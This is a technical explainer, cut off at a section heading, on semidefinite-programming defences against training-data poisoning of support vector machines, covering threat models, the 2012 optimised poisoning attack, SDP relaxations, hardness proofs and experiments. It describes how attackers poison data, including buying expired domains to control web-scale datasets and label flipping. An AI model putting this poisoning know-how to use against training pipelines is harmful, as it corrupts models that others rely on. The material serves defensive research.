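# Semidefinite programming against training-data poisoning: what it does for support vector machines and why it stops at neural networks

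## Poisoned training data, support vector machines and semidefinite programs

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds, alters or relabels training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves badly. Support vector machines (SVMs) are convenient for studying such attacks because training one means solving a convex optimisation problem with one best answer. An SVM is a classifier from the 1990s that, in its simplest form, separates two classes with a flat boundary. Semidefinite programming is a branch of optimisation in which the unknown is a matrix. It gives approximate answers, in reasonable time, to questions about poisoning that would otherwise need an exhaustive search. Researchers have used it to train SVMs that ignore suspicious points and to bound the damage that any attack of a given size could do. These methods do not apply directly to deep neural networks,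 the models behind current AI systems, for which researchers have developed other defences.

### What the attacker may change

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. In an evasion attack, the attacker instead alters an input after deployment, without changing the model.

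An attacker rarely needs to break into a database to poison training data. Some spam filters learn from the messages that users report, so anyone with an account can supply false labels. Large image collections are often lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what is next downloaded from it. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites earlier work in which buying expired domains could have given an adversary control of 0.01% of a web-scale dataset such as LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of 400 million items.

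A threat model states what the attacker may do and how often. The number of examples within the attacker's reach is the budget. Four powers come up repeatedly, and Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, give formal versions of the last three:

- The attacker adds up to n new points and leaves the clean data as it was.
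- The attacker shifts the features of up to n existing points, each feature by no more than some ε.
- The attacker flips up to n labels and leaves the features alone.
- The attacker removes up to n points and puts arbitrary ones in their place, which costs the defender good data as well as bringing in bad.

Attackers also have different goals. In an untargeted attack, they try to raise the overall error rate. In a targeted attack, they try to change the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs, and in a backdoor attack, they try to cause errors only on inputs that contain a hidden trigger. A defender who monitors only average accuracy will probably miss a targeted attack, because changing one prediction barely affects the average.

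Most of the theory assumes that the attacker knows everything: the training data, the algorithm, its settings. This is pessimistic, but a guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against one who knows less. The worst case is then itself an optimisation problem. Write D for the clean data, T(D) for all the datasets that the attacker could turn it into, and J for the attacker's measure of success:

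maximise J(θ) over D′ in T(D), subject to θ = Train(D′).

The constraint is the difficult part because every candidate dataset D′ requires its own round of training, and the number of candidates is usually enormous or infinite.

### The soft-margin SVM

Each training example has a vector of features x and a label y, which is +1 or −1. A linear SVM learns a weight vector w and predicts the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x⟩. The quantity y⟨w, x⟩ is the example's margin, positive when the prediction is right. In the notation of Xu, Crammer and Schuurmans (2006), in *Robust Support Vector Machine Training via Convex Outlier Ablation*, who leave out the usual constant offset, training means solving the primal problem:

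minimise over w: (β/2)‖w‖² + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩).

The second term is the hinge loss. It is zero when a point's margin is at least 1 and increases by one for each unit the margin falls below that, so a point with margin −3 has a loss of 4. The first term penalises large weights, and β sets how heavily. The margin is "soft" because points may fall short of 1, but this adds to the loss.

A second form of the same problem shows how much each point matters. For any number u, max(0, u) equals the largest value of αu over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, so each point's loss can carry a multiplier αᵢ of its own. Swap the order of minimising over w and maximising over α, which is legitimate here because the problem is convex (a term explained below). For fixed multipliers the best weights are then

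w = (1/β) Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ,

and substituting them back gives the dual problem:

maximise over α: Σᵢ αᵢ − (1/2β) Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩, subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1.

Features enter only through inner products, so a kernel, a function that computes inner products in a richer feature space, can replace those products and give a curved boundary. Many texts, including *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), use a constant C where Xu and colleagues have 1/β, so the multipliers in those texts run from 0 to C.

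Each training point's multiplier αᵢ depends on its margin. Points with margin above 1 have αᵢ = 0 and no effect on w. Points exactly at margin 1 can have any αᵢ from 0 to 1, and points with margin below 1 have αᵢ = 1. Because αᵢ cannot exceed 1, Xu and colleagues conclude that the soft margin limits an outlier's influence. They add that outliers still have the most influence of all training points, since they normally have the largest hinge loss and therefore αᵢ = 1.

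A small example supports both remarks and shows that a single bad point can flip the classifier if it lies far enough out. The data have one feature, with five clean points at x = 1 labelled +1 and five at x = −1 labelled −1, and β = 1. The solution is w = 1, with αᵢ = 0.1 for each point if the multipliers are equal. Adding a point at x = 3 with label −1 leaves w at 1. The new point has a margin of −3, so its multiplier goes to 1, the highest in the set, and the clean multipliers rise to 0.4. If the bad point is at x = 12 instead, the solution becomes w = −1/12, which misclassifies all ten clean points. This happens because the clean points can contribute at most 10 to the sum that makes up w, while the bad point can subtract up to 12.

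The cap applies to the multiplier, but a point contributes its multiplier times its feature vector to w. Limiting its influence therefore requires a bound on the features too, which is why nearly every guarantee for linear SVMs assumes one. An alternative is to cap the loss itself at one, which gives the robust hinge loss but makes the training problem non-convex.

### The 2012 attack

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) presents an algorithm that exploits this weakness. The attacker knows the training data and the learning method, adds one point with a fixed label, and looks for the position that most increases the hinge loss on a separate validation set.

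The method relies on the sorting just described because the optimal multipliers change smoothly as the attack point moves, provided that no training point crosses from one group to another. While the groups stay fixed, the conditions for an optimal SVM give linear equations for the change, and solving them predicts how the classifier will shift. The algorithm starts from a copy of a real example with its label flipped, takes a small step in the direction that raises the validation loss fastest, updates the SVM and repeats until further steps barely raise the loss. With a linear kernel, the damage can grow without limit as the point moves away, so the attack point has to stay inside a box.

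The attack was tested on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0), with 100 training images per run. Adding a single attack image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. These were example runs on a very small training set. Averaged over repeated runs, the error grew steadily as more attack images were added, but with high variance. Arguably the more informative result is that a mislabelled image did much less damage before optimisation than after it.

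Gradient ascent stops at a local peak, so a result like this is only a lower bound on the damage one point can do. The true worst case is hard to find. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) describes even choosing the worst L labels to flip as NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known or expected, and uses heuristics instead. A defender needs an upper bound on the damage any attack can do. A proved bound of this kind is called a certificate.

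### Convexity, duality and semidefinite programs

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The function u² + v² is convex, but uv is not, because it equals −1 at both (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and rises to 0 halfway between them. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a method that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck at a worse one. The SVM's primal problem is convex in w, but it stops being convex if each training point also gets an unknown flag η that decides whether its loss counts, because this introduces products of unknowns.

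Semidefinite programs recover it by working with matrices. A symmetric matrix A is positive semidefinite, written A ⪰ 0, if zᵀAz ≥ 0 for every vector z, or equivalently if it has no negative eigenvalue. For a 2×2 matrix with diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b, the condition is a ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and ac ≥ b². The notation A ⪰ B means A − B is positive semidefinite.

*Semidefinite Programming* (Vandenberghe and Boyd, 1996), the standard survey, defines a semidefinite program (SDP) as the problem of minimising a linear function while keeping a matrix positive semidefinite, where the matrix's entries depend linearly on the unknowns. The average of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite, so the problem is convex. For example, suppose we want to minimise u + v, and the matrix has u and v on its diagonal and 1 in both other entries. This matrix is positive semidefinite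 when u and v are positive and uv ≥ 1, so the minimum is 2, reached at u = v = 1.

Every SDP has a dual, and any solution the dual allows gives a bound on the original problem's optimal value, a property called weak duality. In the example, a second matrix with 1s on the diagonal and z off it is positive semidefinite when z lies between −1 and 1. The trace of the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is never negative. Here that trace is u + v + 2z, so u + v ≥ −2z for every allowed u and v. Setting z = −1/2 proves that the total is at least 1, and setting z = −1 proves that it is at least 2. When the problem is to maximise harm, the inequality reverses, so any allowed dual solution, even a poor one, gives an upper limit on the harm an attack can do.

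The Schur complement allows squares and ratios to be written in this form. If d > 0, the matrix with diagonal entries t and d and off-diagonal entry b is positive semidefinite exactly when t ≥ b²/d. This inequality is nonlinear, but the matrix is linear in t, b and d. The same rule holds when blocks of a larger matrix replace the single entries.

### Lifting a product into a matrix

Suppose the objective contains the product of two flags, η₁ and η₂, each of which is 0 or 1. Lifting introduces a matrix M to stand for ηηᵀ, with entries M₁₁ = η₁², M₁₂ = η₁η₂ and M₂₂ = η₂². The objective is now linear in M, but the equation M = ηηᵀ is still non-convex. The relaxation replaces this equation with the weaker constraint M ⪰ ηηᵀ. By the Schur complement, this is equivalent to requiring the 3×3 matrix with rows (M₁₁, M₁₂, η₁), (M₁₂, M₂₂, η₂) and (η₁, η₂, 1) to be positive semidefinite, and the result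 is an SDP.

The relaxed problem can have a lower minimum than the original. For example, the minimum of the product η₁η₂ over flags that are 0 or 1 is 0. The relaxation replaces this product with the matrix entry M₁₂ and requires M₁₁ = η₁ and M₂₂ = η₂, which is true for such flags because 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Its minimum is −1/8, at η₁ = η₂ = 1/4, because the relaxed matrix no longer has to come from two flags. Without the conditions on the diagonal, M₁₁ and M₂₂ can grow without limit, which lets M₁₂ fall without limit and makes the gap infinite.

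How much accuracy a relaxation loses depends on the problem. Vandenberghe and Boyd report the best-known success, Goemans and Williamson's result on splitting a network into two parts to cut as many links as possible. The bound from lifting is at most 14% off for that problem, but this guarantee does not transfer to poisoning.

### What a solver costs

Interior-point methods, the usual solvers, approach the answer from inside the allowed region by adding a barrier term that grows without limit near the boundary, then reducing its relative weight in stages. For the example with uv ≥ 1, the barrier is −log(uv − 1), and raising τ in τ(u + v) − log(uv − 1) reduces its relative weight. The minimum is at u = v ≈ 1.618 for τ = 1, 1.051 for τ = 10 and 1.005 for τ = 100, which approaches the true answer of 1.

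Vandenberghe and Boyd put the number of iterations at 5 to 50 over a wide range of problem sizes, so it is rarely the problem. The difficulty is the work per iteration, which grows as q²n² for q unknowns and an n×n matrix if the solver exploits no special structure. Two flags give 5 unknowns and a 3×3 matrix, hence a few hundred operations per iteration. A hundred training points give 5,150 unknowns and roughly 3 × 10¹¹ operations, and a thousand points give about 2.5 × 10¹⁷.

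Exploiting structure reduces this considerably. Song and Zhang (2026), in *A Matrix Lee–Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming*, give the fastest known running time for programs with fewer equality constraints than matrix rows. With one constraint per diagonal entry, as in lifting, their bound grows as about n³·⁵ and only matches earlier ones, so doubling the training set still multiplies the time by about eleven. A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore still be impractical for large training sets. *Heuristic Bundle Upper Bound Based Polyhedral Bundle Method for Semidefinite Programming* (2025) describes interior-point methods as practical for small and medium problems but prohibitively slow and memory-intensive for large ones.

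### Three questions that look alike

Work on "robustness to poisoning" may be about any of three problems, and an answer to one is not an answer to the others.

One question is how to train a classifier when some of the data may be bad. The semidefinite program of Xu and colleagues addresses this question. Researchers usually judge such a classifier by its error rate under the noise or attacks they tried. A low error rate in those tests doesn't guarantee a low error rate under other attacks.

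Another question is how much harm any allowed attack could do to a fixed defence, and the answer is a number. In the ten-point example, suppose that the defender discards every point with |x| above 9 before training, a crude form of sanitization. The clean points then always outweigh a single added point, so w stays at exactly 1 wherever the attacker puts that point. This certifies, without simulating any attacks, that one added point can do zero harm.

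The third is whether any allowed change to the training data could alter the prediction on one particular input. The output is yes or no. A certifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe prediction, and complete if it certifies every safe one. A bound on average error does not answer this question. If poisoning can raise the error on 1,000 test cases by at most one percentage point, it could still cause ten new mistakes, and the input in question may be one of them. A safe prediction can also be wrong. For example, a classifier that outputs +1 for every input, whatever its training data, always passes this test.

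A loose relaxation also affects each case differently. In training, the relaxed solution may contain fractional flags and a matrix that matches no real choice of points, and the classifier built from it may be poor. In bounding harm, the certificate stays valid but may be too pessimistic to be useful. For a single prediction, certification may fail even though no attack could change the prediction.

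## Training an SVM while choosing which points to ignore

A defender who suspects that some training points are bad could try every way of leaving a few out and keep the best classifier. This would take about 75 million training runs to discard five points from 100, and about 2.6 × 10²³ to discard ten from 1,000. A semidefinite program replaces this search with a single convex problem, but its answer is approximate. Approximation is probably unavoidable, because several versions of the exact problem are known to be intractable in the worst case.

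### How hard the exact problem is

*Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) studies a problem called SVM with outliers. Given n points, of which z may be outliers, the task is to find the n − z points that a flat boundary separates with the widest margin. The margin is hard, so every kept point must lie on the correct side. Ding, Yang and Huang prove that the problem is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with answers that are quick to check) even in the one-class case, where one class is a single point at the origin.

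Their proof turns 3-SAT, the puzzle of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three variables each, into a dataset. Every variable becomes a pair of points on opposite sides of the origin. No boundary can separate both points from the origin, so the defender has to discard one from each pair, which uses up the whole budget z. The choice of which point to discard sets the variable to true or false. Each clause becomes another point, which the defender must keep because the budget is spent, and that point narrows the margin unless the chosen values satisfy the clause. A fast way to find the widest margin would therefore also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

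Unless P = NP, the same proof rules out any method that gets within a fraction ε of the best margin in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε. In the proof, ε shrinks as the puzzle grows, so a fast method that always gets within a fixed fraction, such as 10%, might still exist.

The other hardness result concerns a single prediction. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who can only flip labels and knows only that the victim will train some linear classifier. They define a dataset's robustness, for a given test point, as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test point the label the attacker wants. Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete.

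The reduction starts from the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of nodes in a network that touches every link. Nodes become points labelled −1 and links become points labelled +1. The construction is meant to ensure that a link's point can keep its label only if the attacker flips the label of at least one of the link's two nodes, so that the attack with the fewest flips gives the smallest cover. As printed, it works only for classifiers without a constant offset. With an offset, a classifier that counts how many features equal 1 fits all the training points and gives the attacker the desired prediction with no flips. Adding enough copies of the origin with label +1 fixes this, so the theorem still holds.

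In practice, Gupta and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they split the data into parts, solve each part exactly as an integer program and add up the results. For the upper bound, they train a classifier on the data plus many copies of the test point with the attacker's label, then count the training labels it gets wrong. On a dataset of handwritten 4s and 0s with 1,404 training images, the lower bound averaged 0.03 flips and the upper bound about 11. On census data with 80,136 records, the averages were 87 and 2,542. The definition requires a perfect fit to the flipped labels, but a soft-margin SVM allows some errors, so a real SVM could change its prediction after fewer flips than the lower bound.

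### A flag for every training point

Xu and colleagues give each training example a flag ηᵢ, which is 1 if the example counts and 0 if training ignores it. Multiplying each hinge loss by its flag would be the obvious objective, but then the cheapest choice is to ignore everything. It would also break a useful property of the hinge loss, which is never smaller than the classification error (1 for a mistake, 0 otherwise). They therefore charge for ignoring a point, and call the result the η-hinge loss:

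η · max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩) + 1 − η.

This is a weighted average of the point's hinge loss and 1, so minimising over the flag gives the smaller of the two, min(1, hinge loss), which is called the robust hinge loss. The best flag is 1 if the hinge loss is below 1, which means that the classifier gets the point right, and 0 if the hinge loss is above 1. Training with flags therefore has the same minimum and the same best weights as training with the robust hinge loss, and nothing has been approximated so far. The flags may take any value from 0 to 1, but some best choice always consists of 0s and 1s.

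The problem is still difficult because the objective is convex in w for fixed flags and linear in the flags for fixed w, but not convex in both together. Yu, Aslan and Schuurmans prove in *A Polynomial-time Form of Robust Regression* (2012) that, for regression, minimising a bounded loss is NP-hard unless the loss is constant.

A three-point example shows what can go wrong. Take β = 1 and one feature, with clean points at x = 1 (label +1) and x = −1 (label −1) and a poisoned point at x = 10 with label −1. Both clean points have margin w, and the poisoned one has margin −10w. The ordinary SVM minimises

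w²/2 + 2 max(0, 1 − w) + max(0, 1 + 10w).

Lowering w reduces the poisoned point's loss at a rate of 10 and raises the clean points' combined loss at a rate of 2, so w falls until the poisoned point's loss reaches zero, at w = −0.1. The objective there is 0.005 + 2.2 = 2.205, and both clean points are misclassified. With the robust hinge loss, the best weight is w = 1. The objective is then 1.5, with 0.5 from the size of the weight, 1 from the poisoned point and 0 from the clean points.

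The usual heuristic for such problems alternates between choosing the best flags for a fixed w and retraining with those flags fixed. Suppose it starts from the ordinary SVM's answer of −0.1. Each clean point has a hinge loss of 1.1, so the heuristic sets its flag to 0 and discards it. The poisoned point has a loss of 0, so the heuristic sets its flag to 1 and keeps it. Retraining on the poisoned point alone gives −0.1 again, so the procedure stops there, with an objective value of 2.005.

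Minimising the robust hinge loss exactly would make the SVM much harder to fool. In the earlier example with ten clean points at 1 and −1, one bad point at x = 12 reversed the ordinary SVM. With the robust hinge loss, the objective is 0.5 plus one for each bad point at w = 1, and more than 10 at any negative w, because all ten clean points hit the cap. The attacker would therefore need ten bad points instead of one.

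### The semidefinite program

To get a convex problem, Xu and colleagues first take the dual for fixed flags, in the same way as for the ordinary SVM. The best weights for given multipliers are w = (1/β) Σᵢ ηᵢαᵢyᵢxᵢ, and the joint problem becomes

minimise over η, maximise over α: Σᵢ (1 − ηᵢ) + Σᵢ ηᵢαᵢ − (1/2β) Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼηᵢηⱼGᵢⱼ,

where Gᵢⱼ = yᵢyⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ and every flag and multiplier lies between 0 and 1. A kernel can replace the inner products here as well.

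The flags appear in this expression either alone or in products of two, so lifting applies. If we write M for ηηᵀ, the objective is linear in η and M for any fixed α, and the maximum of a family of linear functions is convex. The only non-convex part left is the equation M = ηηᵀ, and Xu and colleagues' only approximation is to relax it to M ⪰ ηηᵀ.

A standard solver still needs the inner maximisation over α in another form. Let ν and ω be vectors of non-negative multipliers for the constraints α ≥ 0 and α ≤ 1, and let G∘M be the entry-by-entry product of the two matrices. If G∘M is invertible, the terms of the objective that involve α have a maximum of at most

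(β/2)(η + ν − ω)ᵀ(G∘M)⁻¹(η + ν − ω) + Σᵢ ωᵢ,

and the best ν and ω make this an equality. The first term is the matrix version of b²/d, so the Schur complement applies. The final program minimises a single number δ, which is the objective minus the number of training points. Its constraints are ν ≥ 0, ω ≥ 0, 0 ≤ η ≤ 1, M ⪰ ηηᵀ, and one further matrix that must be positive semidefinite. That matrix has G∘M in its top left block, η + ν − ω as its last column and last row, and (2/β)(δ + Σᵢ ηᵢ − Σᵢ ωᵢ) in the bottom right corner. For 100 training points there are about 5,350 unknowns, nearly all of them entries of M.

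### The constraint that does the work

As stated, this program gives a lower bound of zero for every dataset without all-zero feature vectors. With every flag set to 1, so that every point is kept, M = ηηᵀ + cI satisfies the constraint M ⪰ ηηᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and c is any positive number. The cI term subtracts (c/2β) Σᵢ αᵢ²‖xᵢ‖² from the expression maximised over the multipliers, so the objective is at most Σᵢ β/(2c‖xᵢ‖²), which shrinks to zero as c grows. The objective cannot be negative, so zero is the relaxation's lower bound. In the three-point example, c = 1,000 already gives an objective of about 0.001, against a true minimum of 1.5.

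The relaxation is vacuous without the constraint diag(M) = η, which sets each diagonal entry of M equal to the corresponding flag. As in the earlier example with two flags, this constraint stops the diagonal of M from growing. Xu and colleagues include it only in a stronger version of the relaxation, which they call a minor improvement.

The paper does not state which version its experiments used. A solver that stopped at a large but finite c might still return a usable classifier. For large c, w points in the direction of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ/‖xᵢ‖², which gives distant points less weight. In the three-point example that sum is 1 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.9, which has the correct sign. But the classifier would then be a kind of reweighted average of the data rather than an approximation to the robust hinge loss.

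Even with the diagonal constraint, the relaxation is not tight. Take η = (1, 1, 0.2) and M = ηηᵀ + diag(0, 0, 0.16). The last diagonal entry is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, as required. Writing s for α₁ + α₂ and a for α₃, the multipliers now maximise

0.8 + s + 0.2a − (s − 2a)²/2 − 8a².

The maximum is at a = 0.1375 and s = 1.275, where the value is about 1.451, below the true minimum of 1.5.

This M is the average of ηηᵀ when the poisoned point is kept at random with probability 0.2. If the multipliers could be chosen separately for each outcome, the average objective value would be 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2.205 = 1.641, which is worse than dropping the point outright. The gap arises because the relaxed problem has to use the same multipliers for both outcomes, which makes its objective value lower than this average.

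The relaxation also allows matrices that no probability distribution over 0/1 flags could produce, and these lower the minimum further. For the three points, the relaxed minimum is about 1.28, near η = (0.86, 0.86, 0.65). These flags hardly distinguish the poison from the clean data, so the classifier depends on how one extracts it from the solution. The dual formula gives w ≈ 0.61, which classifies both clean points correctly. Retraining an SVM with the flags as weights gives w = −0.1 again, because the poisoned point still pulls with strength 6.5, against 1.72 for the two clean points combined. Tighter relaxations exist for SVMs whose loss is a fixed penalty per misclassified point.

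### Fixing the share of points to keep

A point with a low flag is not necessarily an outlier. Where two classes overlap, some genuine points will be on the wrong side of any boundary, and the robust hinge loss also ignores those. For defenders who want to find the bad points, Xu and colleagues propose a variant that removes the penalty 1 − ηᵢ and instead requires the flags to sum to at least a fraction ρ of the number of training points. Training can then drop a fraction 1 − ρ of the points without penalty, and it will drop those with the largest hinge losses. The same steps lead to a semidefinite program, which needs the diagonal constraint for the same reason as before. However, the objective is no longer an upper bound on the number of training mistakes, and the defender has to guess ρ.

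*Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (2014) gives a guarantee for exact solutions to a closely related problem, in which an SVM discards a share μ of its training points. The breakdown point is the largest share of the data that an attacker can replace with any values without being able to make the learned function arbitrarily large. For the learned function without its constant offset, the breakdown point is exactly μ if μ < r/2 and ν − μ ≤ 2(r − 2μ), where r is the smaller class's share of the data and ν is a setting that controls how many points influence the boundary. With balanced classes and μ = 0.1, for example, ν can be as high as 0.7. If the second condition fails, the breakdown point is below μ, even though training still discards that share of the points.

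This is a guarantee against arbitrary corruption, which the semidefinite program lacks, but it applies to the exact solution of a non-convex problem. It is also weaker than it may sound, because a function that stays bounded can still be wrong everywhere, as w = −0.1 is in the three-point example.

### Tests with random outliers

Xu and colleagues tested both programs on synthetic data with 50 training points. Twenty points came from each of two overlapping bell-shaped clusters, for which the best possible classifier has an error of 2.2%. The other ten came from a distant ring around the origin, with labels chosen by coin toss. The ring's radius was 15, 35, 55 or 75. They averaged each result over 50 repetitions, each with 2,000 clean test points.

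The ordinary SVM's error rose markedly as the ring moved outwards, while the robust methods' error rose much less. The fixed-share variant with ρ = 0.8 did best, followed by the η-hinge version. The comparison probably overstates the fixed-share variant's advantage, because a real defender would not know the share of outliers. Here ten of the 50 points, or 20%, were on the ring, so ρ = 0.8 was exactly right. However, the researchers set β for all these methods to the value that worked best for the ordinary SVM on the test set, which if anything favours the ordinary SVM.

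The fixed-share variant was also reasonably good at finding bad points. The researchers defined outliers as the training examples that the best linear classifier gets wrong. These made up about 10% of the set, because around half of the ring points received the correct label by chance. Ranking examples by their flags gave an F-measure (a combined score for precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of about 0.85, which fell to about 0.75 when ρ was too high. The largest flag stayed near 1 until ρ dropped below a certain value, then fell. That value matched the true number of outliers. This pattern would let defenders estimate ρ from the data, though the researchers had no theory to explain it.

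The second set of tests used ten pairs of easily confused speech sounds, such as b and p, from TIMIT, a collection of recordings divided into individual sounds. Each pair had 100 training examples and 5,000 test examples. The researchers planted no outliers, but they expected unvoiced sounds such as p and s to contain many natural ones. Both robust methods were significantly better than the ordinary SVM on six pairs and not significantly different on the other four. Two older robust SVMs, which shrink the influence of suspicious points without flags, did worse than the ordinary SVM on nine of the ten pairs.

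The training sets had to be this small. Xu and colleagues describe the amount of computation required as the main drawback and say that the solvers of the time could handle at most a few hundred points.

For data poisoning, the more basic limitation is that nobody chose these outliers to do harm. The ring points had random positions and labels, so about half of them supported the correct classifier, and the speech data contained only its existing noise. The tests predate the optimised attack of Biggio, Nelson and Laskov by six years. The program also gives no certificate, because its optimum is only a lower bound on the training objective for one particular dataset. Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues derived certificates in 2017 for SVMs trained on cleaned data.

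### Relaxed clipping

In 2010, some of the same researchers extended the construction to any convex loss, including the squared loss used in regression. *Relaxed Clipping*, by Yu, Yang and colleagues, caps the loss at 1 and gives each point a flag as before. It includes the diagonal constraint from the start, and it avoids solving a large semidefinite program by moving that constraint into the objective with multipliers. The best M for a given α then comes from the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue of a certain matrix. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by this matrix finds the eigenvector without storing the full matrix, and each multiplication takes time proportional to the number of points times the number of features.

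The optimal M usually doesn't correspond to one actual set of flags, so the method rounds it by reading fractional flags off the matrix and retraining with them as weights. The result can be no further from optimal than the gap between its objective value and the relaxation's lower bound. This is an advantage over alternating minimisation, which gives no sign when it has stopped at a suboptimal solution.

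In a synthetic regression test with 200 training points, these gaps averaged under 2%. With 20% of the data likely to be corrupted, the relaxed method's error was 2.68, compared with 25.11 for least squares and 2.75 for alternating minimisation. A classification test, also with 200 examples, used randomly flipped labels. At a noise level of 20%, the error on clean labels was 19.5% for logistic regression, 11.3% for alternating minimisation and 10.1% for the relaxed method. The last two figures are too close to tell apart, given their standard deviations of 3.5 and 8.2 points.

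These small gaps are encouraging, but they depend on the data. On the three-point example with the hinge loss, this rounding step returns w = −0.1.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the rounded solution's objective value stays below a fixed limit however extreme the outliers are, provided that the loss has bounded slope and that either the target values or the kernel is bounded. Classification labels are always bounded, so the condition holds, but a guarantee of this type doesn't distinguish a poisoned classifier from the correct one. Setting w = 0 gives a hinge loss of exactly 1 per point, so even the ordinary SVM's objective value never exceeds the number of training points.

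In 2012, Yu, Aslan and Schuurmans wrote that the earlier work had not proved its final estimator robust. Their method, for regression, uses a matrix that stands for ηηᵀ divided by the sum of the flags, so each row must add up to that row's flag. This relaxation is simpler and tighter, and with it they prove that a single corrupted observation, however extreme, can shift the estimate only by a bounded amount. They also show that no method that minimises a convex loss can offer this guarantee for regression when the inputs are unbounded. They call the achievement modest, since it covers only one bad observation and an attacker would normally control more.

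### Tests against deliberate attacks

After developing their attacks on SVMs, Biggio and colleagues suggested in 2014 that researchers examine capped losses such as the ramp loss, because these limit the effect of any single attack point. The ramp loss is essentially the robust hinge loss. No one seems to have tested the 2006 semidefinite program against an optimised attack.

The closest evidence comes from Ding and colleagues, who tested a later robust SVM based on a rescaled hinge loss. This loss also flattens out for badly misclassified points, but training reweights the points over a few rounds instead of solving a semidefinite program. The comparison used two attacks designed to do damage. Min-Max places harmful points while evading simple filters, and ALFA chooses labels to flip. The other defences sanitized the data. One of these, DBSCAN, keeps the largest dense cluster in each class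 and discards the rest.

Ding and colleagues varied the share of poisoned points from 4% to 10% on three real datasets of 1,520 to 8,124 examples, and repeated every experiment 20 times. Under the Min-Max attack, DBSCAN followed by an ordinary SVM was considerably more accurate than the other defences, including the robust SVM. On synthetic data, every defence lost accuracy as the poisoned share rose, though DBSCAN was much more stable than the rest.

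Ding and colleagues attribute the weakness of robust SVMs, including the method of Xu and colleagues, to the attacker's freedom to put outliers anywhere in the feature space. This criticism is only partly right for the robust hinge loss. As the ten-point example shows, the cap removes the advantage of placing a point very far away, at least when training finds the true minimum. But an attacker can instead place poison close to the clean data, where its hinge loss is small enough for training to keep it. Cleaning by distance or density can also miss poison near the clean data, and Ding and colleagues found that this weakness grows with the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the clean points vary. Their proof that DBSCAN removes all the poison assumes that every poisoned point lies at least a fixed distance from the region the clean data occupy,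 and that the clean sample is dense enough to fill that region.

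## Tighter relaxations that count misclassified points

The robust hinge loss stops growing once a point is misclassified. The 0–1 loss is simpler: every training point with a margin below 1 costs the same amount, and every other point costs nothing. Choi, Cepeda and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties*, write the training problem as

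minimise over w: ‖w‖² + λ · (number of points with yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ < 1).

The count includes points that are on the correct side of the boundary but too close to it. Setting λ = 2/β puts the objective on twice the scale used so far, so β = 1 corresponds to λ = 2. In the three-point example, with clean points at 1 and −1 and a poisoned point at 10, the best weight is again w = 1. Its objective value is 3, of which 1 comes from the weight and 2 from the poisoned point.

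When Cortes and Vapnik introduced the soft-margin SVM in 1995, they wanted to penalise a small power of each point's shortfall, which is close to counting errors. That problem is NP-hard for any power below 1, so they suggested the first power, which is the hinge loss.

### An integer program with a large constant

In 2011, Brooks wrote the problem with a flag zᵢ for each point. Here 1 means that the point may miss the margin, so these flags run the opposite way to the η of Xu and colleagues. The program is

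minimise ‖w‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ, subject to yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 − Mzᵢ and zᵢ = 0 or 1.

If zᵢ = 0, the point must have its full margin. If zᵢ = 1 and M is large enough, the constraint has no effect and the objective rises by λ.

Integer-programming solvers use branch and bound, which fixes some flags, lets the rest take any value from 0 to 1, and solves the resulting convex problem. If its minimum is worse than the best solution found so far, the solver can discard every combination that shares the fixed flags. This only works if the relaxed minimum is reasonably close to the true one, and here it is close to zero. Setting w = 0 and every zᵢ = 1/M satisfies all the constraints and gives an objective value of λn/M for n points. For the three points and M = 1,000, that value is 0.006, while the true minimum is 3.

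The relaxed problem is also a familiar one. For a given w, the cheapest allowed flag is the point's hinge loss divided by M. Substituting this into the objective gives

‖w‖² + (λ/M) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩),

which is the ordinary SVM with a very small weight on the loss. It is as vulnerable to outliers as before: in the three-point example the relaxed solution is w = −0.008, which has the wrong sign.

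Brooks tried the integer program on 1,425 instances. Choi and colleagues report that the solver finished 39% of them within ten minutes. On the rest, the gap between the best solution and the proved bound averaged over 70%. Choi and colleagues did little better with a current solver, which solved no instance with 200 points.

Some researchers have kept the integer program and tried to solve it faster. Baldomero-Naranjo, Martínez-Merino and Rodríguez-Chía (2024), in *Tightening big Ms in Integer Programming Formulations for Support Vector Machines*, give three ways to compute smaller constants for the closely related ramp loss. *Support vector machines with the hard-margin loss* describes earlier exact methods as limited in scale. It uses combinatorial Benders' cuts, which are extra constraints that rule out impossible combinations of flags.

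### Convexifying a single square

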